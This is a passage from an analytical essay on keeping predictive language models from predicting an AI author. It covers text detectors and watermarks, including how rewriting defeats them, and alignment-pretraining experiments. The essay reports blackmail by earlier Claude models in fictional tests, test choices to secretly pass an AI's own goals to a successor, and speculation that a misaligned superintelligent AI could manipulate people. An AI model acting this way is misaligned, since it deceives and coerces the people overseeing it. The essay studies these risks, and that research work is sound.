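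Current detectors would not achieve this. The detector in the earlier example had 72 percent sensitivity and a 4.5 percent false-positive rate, so removing every page it flagged would lower the AI share from 24 percent to about 8.5 percent. A detector that caught 99 percent of AI pages and wrongly flagged one human page in 1,000 would lower the share to about 0.3 percent. The odds of an AI author would then start at about 1 to 316, close to the odds when 1 percent of date labels are wrong.

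That is probably enough for polished prose. But for work beyond human ability, it matters whether the model predicts an AI author never or almost never. If the odds of an AI author start at zero, no likelihood ratio can raise them, but if they start at 1 to 316, a ratio of 1,000 raises the probability to 76 percent. Hubinger and colleagues note that if any AI text gets through, the rule "never predict any AI data" no longer fits the training data, and the model is very unlikely to learn it. In a corpus of a billion pages, even the better detector would leave about three million counterexamples. Some AI text would get through inside human text, since journalists and researchers often quote chatbots.

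Filtering can also change which signs a model associates with AI. Detectors mostly miss AI text that lacks the usual style markers, so the AI text left in the corpus will be harder to recognize by its style but probably as polished as before.

Cleaning the data with a detector that mistakes polished human pages for AI would make polish a stronger sign of an AI author. In the running invented example, 30 percent of human pages and 90 percent of AI pages are flawless. If the detector wrongly removed half of the flawless human pages and 2 percent of the other human pages, only 18 percent of the remaining human pages would be flawless. The likelihood ratio for polish would rise from 3 to 5, provided that the detector missed flawless and flawed AI pages at the same rate.

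Even with perfect filtering, a model might still predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues warn that nobody knows how to control what a model learns about the way its data was collected. It could learn that the text always passes for human, rather than that AI systems never write it, and then predict an AI whose writing would pass the filter. They also point out that a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into writing text that serves its aims. A filter that checks for human authors would accept that text.

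### Watermarks

A watermark could identify AI text without relying on its style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) explains the version for Claude, which builds on a method from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine this instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

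A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose each choice is between two equally good words and the key always picks one of them. A person who doesn't know the key will pick the same word half the time. The chance of matching the key every time is one in eight after three choices, so a match is almost no evidence that the writer used the key. After 20 choices, the chance is about one in a million.

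A careful human writer should be no more likely to match a watermark's key than a careless one, so a watermark filter would not mistakenly remove polished human prose. This is an important advantage over detectors that judge style.

Watermark detection has large gaps, however. Anthropic says its key can detect only Claude's involvement, so a developer would also need access to a detector for every other company's models. Short texts, factual passages and code carry a weaker mark because they leave few free choices of wording. When Claude only proofreads a human text, it may change too little to detect, while a text it has heavily edited looks the same to the detector as one it wrote. A complete rewrite removes the mark. People who run open models on their own computers control how the program picks words, so they can leave the watermark out.

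Watermarks also do little about the AI text already online. Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with European Union rules that took effect on August 2, 2026, and is adding it to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable on some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, if users change the settings that control word choice. Developers can use crawl dates to find text from before ChatGPT, and watermarks will help identify some of the AI text from late 2026 onward. For most of the text from the nearly four years in between, developers have only detectors that rely on style.

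## Keeping requests within what a human could have written

Users rarely control a model's training data, but they do control what they ask for. A request can go beyond what a human could have written by asking for more than any person could produce in the stated circumstances, or for more polished prose than people usually write. Asking for too much content is the more serious problem, because there is a limit to how strongly polished prose can suggest an AI author, but no such limit for work beyond human ability. A user who has to compromise is therefore better off asking for less ambitious work before asking for less polished prose.

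### One memo, three requests

Suppose that a user wants a memo from 2026 on whether a city should replace its lead pipes. If content and polish vary independently for each kind of author, then

odds of an AI author = prior odds × ratio for the content × ratio for the polish

The prior odds below come from estimates given earlier, and the ratios are invented.

In the most demanding version, the user asks for a flawless 30,000-word report that the author started in the evening and delivered the next morning. Someone who typed 1,000 words an hour for twelve hours would finish less than half of it and have no time for research. Suppose an AI is 100 times as likely as a human to deliver such a report overnight, and 10 times as likely to leave no mistakes in it.

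A more modest request is for a two-page draft that a colleague wrote over three days. The user types the opening paragraph and leaves in one or two mistakes. A person can easily write two pages in three days, so the ratio for the content is about 1. With the error rates from the earlier example, an AI is one-seventh as likely as a human to write a page with a mistake.

The user could also ask for the memo as a newspaper with copy editors would have published it. The prior share of AI-written text is then about 9 percent, the figure from the 2025 audit of American newspapers, and the ratio for polish is 1.06, as in the earlier newspaper example.

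| Request | Prior odds | Ratio for the content | Ratio for the polish | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless 30,000-word report, overnight | 24 to 76 | 100 | 10 | 99.7% |
| Two-page draft with slips, three days | 24 to 76 | 1 | 1/7 | 4% |
| Edited newspaper article | 9 to 91 | 1 | 1.06 | 9% |

Even if the overnight report were untidy, with a polish ratio of 1/7, the chance of an AI author would still be 82 percent. Giving the author six months helps more than making the report untidy, because a person can write and proofread 30,000 words in that time. If the content ratio falls to 1 and the polish ratio to 2, the chance of an AI author is 39 percent.

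The draft has a low chance of an AI author because of the slips in its opening. Just calling the text a draft would leave that chance at 24 percent, since AI systems write drafts too. But it would avoid the word "flawless", which makes a clean text more likely before the model has written anything.

If a prompt places the text in a venue with editors, the user can ask for clean prose without making the model much more likely to predict an AI author, provided the model treats the venue as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer to condition on an article appearing at a newspaper's web address, which is stronger evidence than the newspaper's name in the prompt. The heading "ARC Technical Report" made GPT-3.5 attempt a full alignment solution, but it did not seem to work on the base model davinci. A line of text may therefore be too weak to set the venue for a base model, the kind of model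 this method suits best.

Specifying the venue, format and voice also helps settle details such as which synonym or punctuation mark comes next. A predictive model has to use some of its capacity on these details, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that a context that settles them would free capacity for the substance of the work.

Too much framing can backfire. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if the context is unlikely enough, a model may treat it as a prompt that someone wrote to get a prediction. Real memos seldom include a statement that their author is human, had no AI help and worked for exactly six months, but chatbot prompts might. A plain title, byline, date and venue look more like the heading of a real memo.

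AI editing makes it harder to say what a human could have written. In 2026, a person can have a chatbot clean up a draft in a minute, so a human with ordinary tools could easily produce flawless prose. If the AI only corrected the spelling, the draft still has a human's ideas and aims, although even light editing can change an argument. The limit on content is also less clear, because someone with a chatbot could deliver 30,000 words overnight. But the chatbot would have written most of them, so a user who wants human ideas should still avoid requesting that much text overnight.

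### Dividing the work

Splitting a large task can keep each piece within what a human could have written. Instead of the 30,000-word report, the user could ask for a short review of the health evidence and, separately, a cost estimate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting alignment research in this way, by running many separate predictions that each cover only a short period.

They warn against using the output of one run as the input to the next. Suppose a model predicts a year of research, and the user then puts the result into a new prompt as existing work. That research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and each further round makes the whole sequence less likely.

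Suppose the work in each round has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. Two chained rounds then have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same probability the model assigned in an earlier example to a superintelligent AI already existing. Such an AI would explain the two rounds about as well as unusually productive humans would. With two separate requests, each would still have a 1 in 100 chance.

After enough rounds, the model should correctly infer that a predictive model like itself produced the research. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this dangerous, because the model might predict that such a system is misaligned.

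Chaining is less of a problem for ordinary work. If each of a memo's three sections would take a person two days, the user can put the first two into the context for the third, as long as the dates in the document leave six days for the whole memo. A person could then plausibly have written the combined text.

Using more separate runs adds risk because any one of them could go wrong. If each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a deceptive AI, 100 runs have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and 1,000 runs have a 63 percent chance. The number of runs matters less if the model would predict the same kind of author from the requests every time and only the user is unsure which kind, because then either all the runs are safe or none are.

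### Putting the model's own text back into its context

A model's output can suggest an AI author even if a person could easily have produced the content. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model infers that it wrote the text in its context and predicts what it would write next. Almost any continuation would then be a correct prediction, so a user could not rely on the model to produce anything in particular. They expect developers to fix this because it would make the model useless. They worry more that the model would infer some other AI author, because its output could then look useful and developers would be less likely to notice the problem.

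Both problems depend on whether a model is better at recognizing AI text than at writing text that passes for human. If its output were indistinguishable from human writing, putting it back into the context would not reveal that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues think recognition is probably easier, because many things are easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of a very large number.

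The tests described earlier support this for essays and articles but not for short chat messages, and they don't show how much a base model's predictions would shift.

Small clues can add up over a long text. Suppose each 500 words of a model's output are 1.5 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human, counting all the clues together. After 5,000 words, the odds of an AI author are 58 times what they were. If they started at 1 to 99, the chance of an AI author rises to 37 percent. Clean spelling alone could raise it only to 9 percent, given the earlier limit of 10 on the ratio for polish. Most of the danger in reusing output therefore comes from AI style markers and other habits of wording.

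The same can happen within a single long answer, so shorter outputs limit the effect. A user who needs to carry results from one run to the next can also restate them in their own words, which removes the polish and the markers. Chaining is still not safe, however, because restating the results does not make them more plausible as human work.

### What asking for less costs

Requests can be ambitious and still stay within human ability. Hubinger and colleagues set the upper limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. A user could ask for the best memo a team of experts might write, provided the context gives the team enough time.

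The limit is most restrictive in fields where models already outperform the best people, because it rules out work that only a model could do. Hubinger and colleagues accept that their method stops working at some level of capability. They hope the first models powerful enough to transform society will be useful below that level, and that people can use them to help align the next ones.

This restriction can also hurt performance on tasks that humans can do. Models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which gives them more computation and makes the text look like the work of a good reasoner. But good reasoning, like strong chess, may come to suggest an AI author, so the context needs to suggest a human one. A human may also divide a problem into steps that do not suit the model. Describing the author as a person with the model's strengths and weaknesses might help,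 but that description could itself suggest an AI.

Another drawback is that a model that predicts a helpful human will falsely say it is human when a user asks what it is. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answers so that they correctly identify the speaker as an AI.

Asking for more than a model can do adds risk without improving the result. To avoid this, Hubinger and colleagues propose making increasingly unlikely requests, measuring the quality of each result and stopping when it no longer improves. If memos by "a competent analyst", "a leading expert" and "a team of leading experts over five years" scored 60, 72 and 72 out of 100, the user would ask for the leading expert.

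The scores should cover only the content. If graders reward polished prose, the series could lead users to write more polished requests that produce no better ideas. For a memo, a grader could correct the spelling in every version before checking the facts and reasoning.

### Does it help to ask for mistakes?

Mistakes suggest that a human wrote the text, so a user might try asking for a few. But mistakes are also evidence about which human wrote it.

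Suppose that an AI writes 24 percent of memos, careful analysts 38 percent and hurried writers 38 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of the AI's memos are flawless, as are 60 percent of the careful analysts' and 10 percent of the hurried writers'. The last row of the table uses the 0.35 percent prior share from the earlier example, in which 1 percent of early date labels were wrong.

| Memo in the context | Careful analyst | Hurried writer | AI |
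|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 47% | 8% | 45% |
| At least one mistake | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| No mistakes, early date label | 85% | 14% | 1% |

A mistake in the text makes an AI author very unlikely, but it also makes the careful analyst the user wanted less likely. A reliable early date makes an AI author even less likely without suggesting a less careful writer.

The table assumes that the mistakes are already in the text. An instruction to add them may have the opposite effect on the predicted author. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. They explain that insecure code suggests a malicious author when nobody requested it, but only an author who follows instructions when the prompt did.

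By the same reasoning, typos that a user requests are weak evidence of a human author. The request may even suggest an AI author, because people would be more likely to ask a chatbot than a colleague to "add a few typos so it sounds human."

It is probably better not to mention mistakes. A user can leave natural slips in the parts they type themselves and run a spell checker on the finished memo, when corrections can no longer affect the prediction.

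### Would an AI author do any harm?

The main objection to the effort of keeping requests within what a human could have written is that a predicted AI author would usually be a harmless assistant, like the ones that presumably wrote most AI text on the web. A clean memo about water pipes, for example, gives a model no reason to predict a malicious author.

For a single memo, the objection is fairly convincing. If the model predicted an AI author for 45 percent of clean memos, and one in 1,000 of those AIs was harmful, about one memo in 2,200 would have a harmful author. A person checking the memo would probably catch many of the problems. But someone who acted on 100,000 pieces of predicted safety research would be relying on about 45 harmful ones.

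The figure of one in 1,000 is invented. Nobody knows the real mix of AIs that a model would predict, because stories and warnings about AI in the training data also affect it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such material matters. They trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the texts about AI. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the training data was extra AI-written documents showing AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant could either give its successor the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own.

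| Texts about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, topics in the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra texts about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the 45 percent does not mean that the ordinary model predicted that almost half of all AIs would misbehave. The extra texts about bad AIs also made no difference on new topics. The large drop in the last row is better evidence that descriptions of AI affect what a model predicts an AI will do.

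The experiment is limited evidence about polished prose because the models were small, the questions were simple, and the prompt stated that the character was an AI. A model might predict something different if the prompt only suggested an AI author.

Removing texts about AI helped less than adding good examples. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a team member said they did not expect to recommend removing such texts, mainly because models would then reason much worse about AI.

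The effect may not survive heavy post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test on a model similar to o4-mini, using 230,000 of the good or bad documents from Tice and colleagues' collection. After training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, the models still differed in the expected direction on the multiple-choice questions, though by less. In more realistic chat tests, the model given bad documents usually behaved about as well as the one given good documents, and both did at least as well as a model given neither. When the models were tested as agents, all three had similar average scores.

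Anthropic had more success with different material. *Teaching Claude why* attributes the blackmail that earlier Claude models committed in fictional tests mostly to the pretrained model, which post-training had failed to correct. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate test, models that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout further harmlessness training.

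The two companies used different documents and different later training, so their results do not directly conflict. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic's later training reinforced the same behavior as the documents. Both companies tested their models after post-training, so their results are weak evidence of which AI a base model would predict.

The mix of predicted AIs may also depend on how much ability the request calls for. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, its author, Evan Hubinger, agrees that current models are quite well aligned. But he argues that making models much more capable changes which characters they are likely to portray, and that a highly capable misaligned character would be much more dangerous. A commenter replies that misaligned characters come from the training data, which contains no real superintelligence,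 so they should be no more capable than humans and people should be able to catch them. Hubinger accepts that predicting a true superintelligence would take a lot of further training, but expects developers to do a lot of it.

The commenter's point is reassuring about clean prose, since a model's training data includes many ordinary chatbots that write that way. It is less reassuring about requests beyond human ability, because the data has few or no real examples of an AI that could do such work, and the model has to rely more on fiction and speculation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's view that what models learn in pretraining about superhuman AIs appears far more negative than what they learn about AIs in general. If so, a request that shows more than human ability is dangerous for two reasons, because it makes the model more likely to predict an AI author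 and makes that AI more likely to be a bad one.

In case the model still predicts an AI author, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding context in which developers build AI by a relatively safe method. The predicted author may then be a safer AI. However, the extra detail makes the whole context less likely, and they doubt that anyone yet knows a safe enough method to name.

Adding good examples to the training data might achieve the same thing without complicating each request. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a very capable model could recognize these examples as artificial and come to portray an AI that distrusts its makers. A reply points out there seems to be no evidence of this, and suggests labeling the stories as synthetic examples of good behavior.
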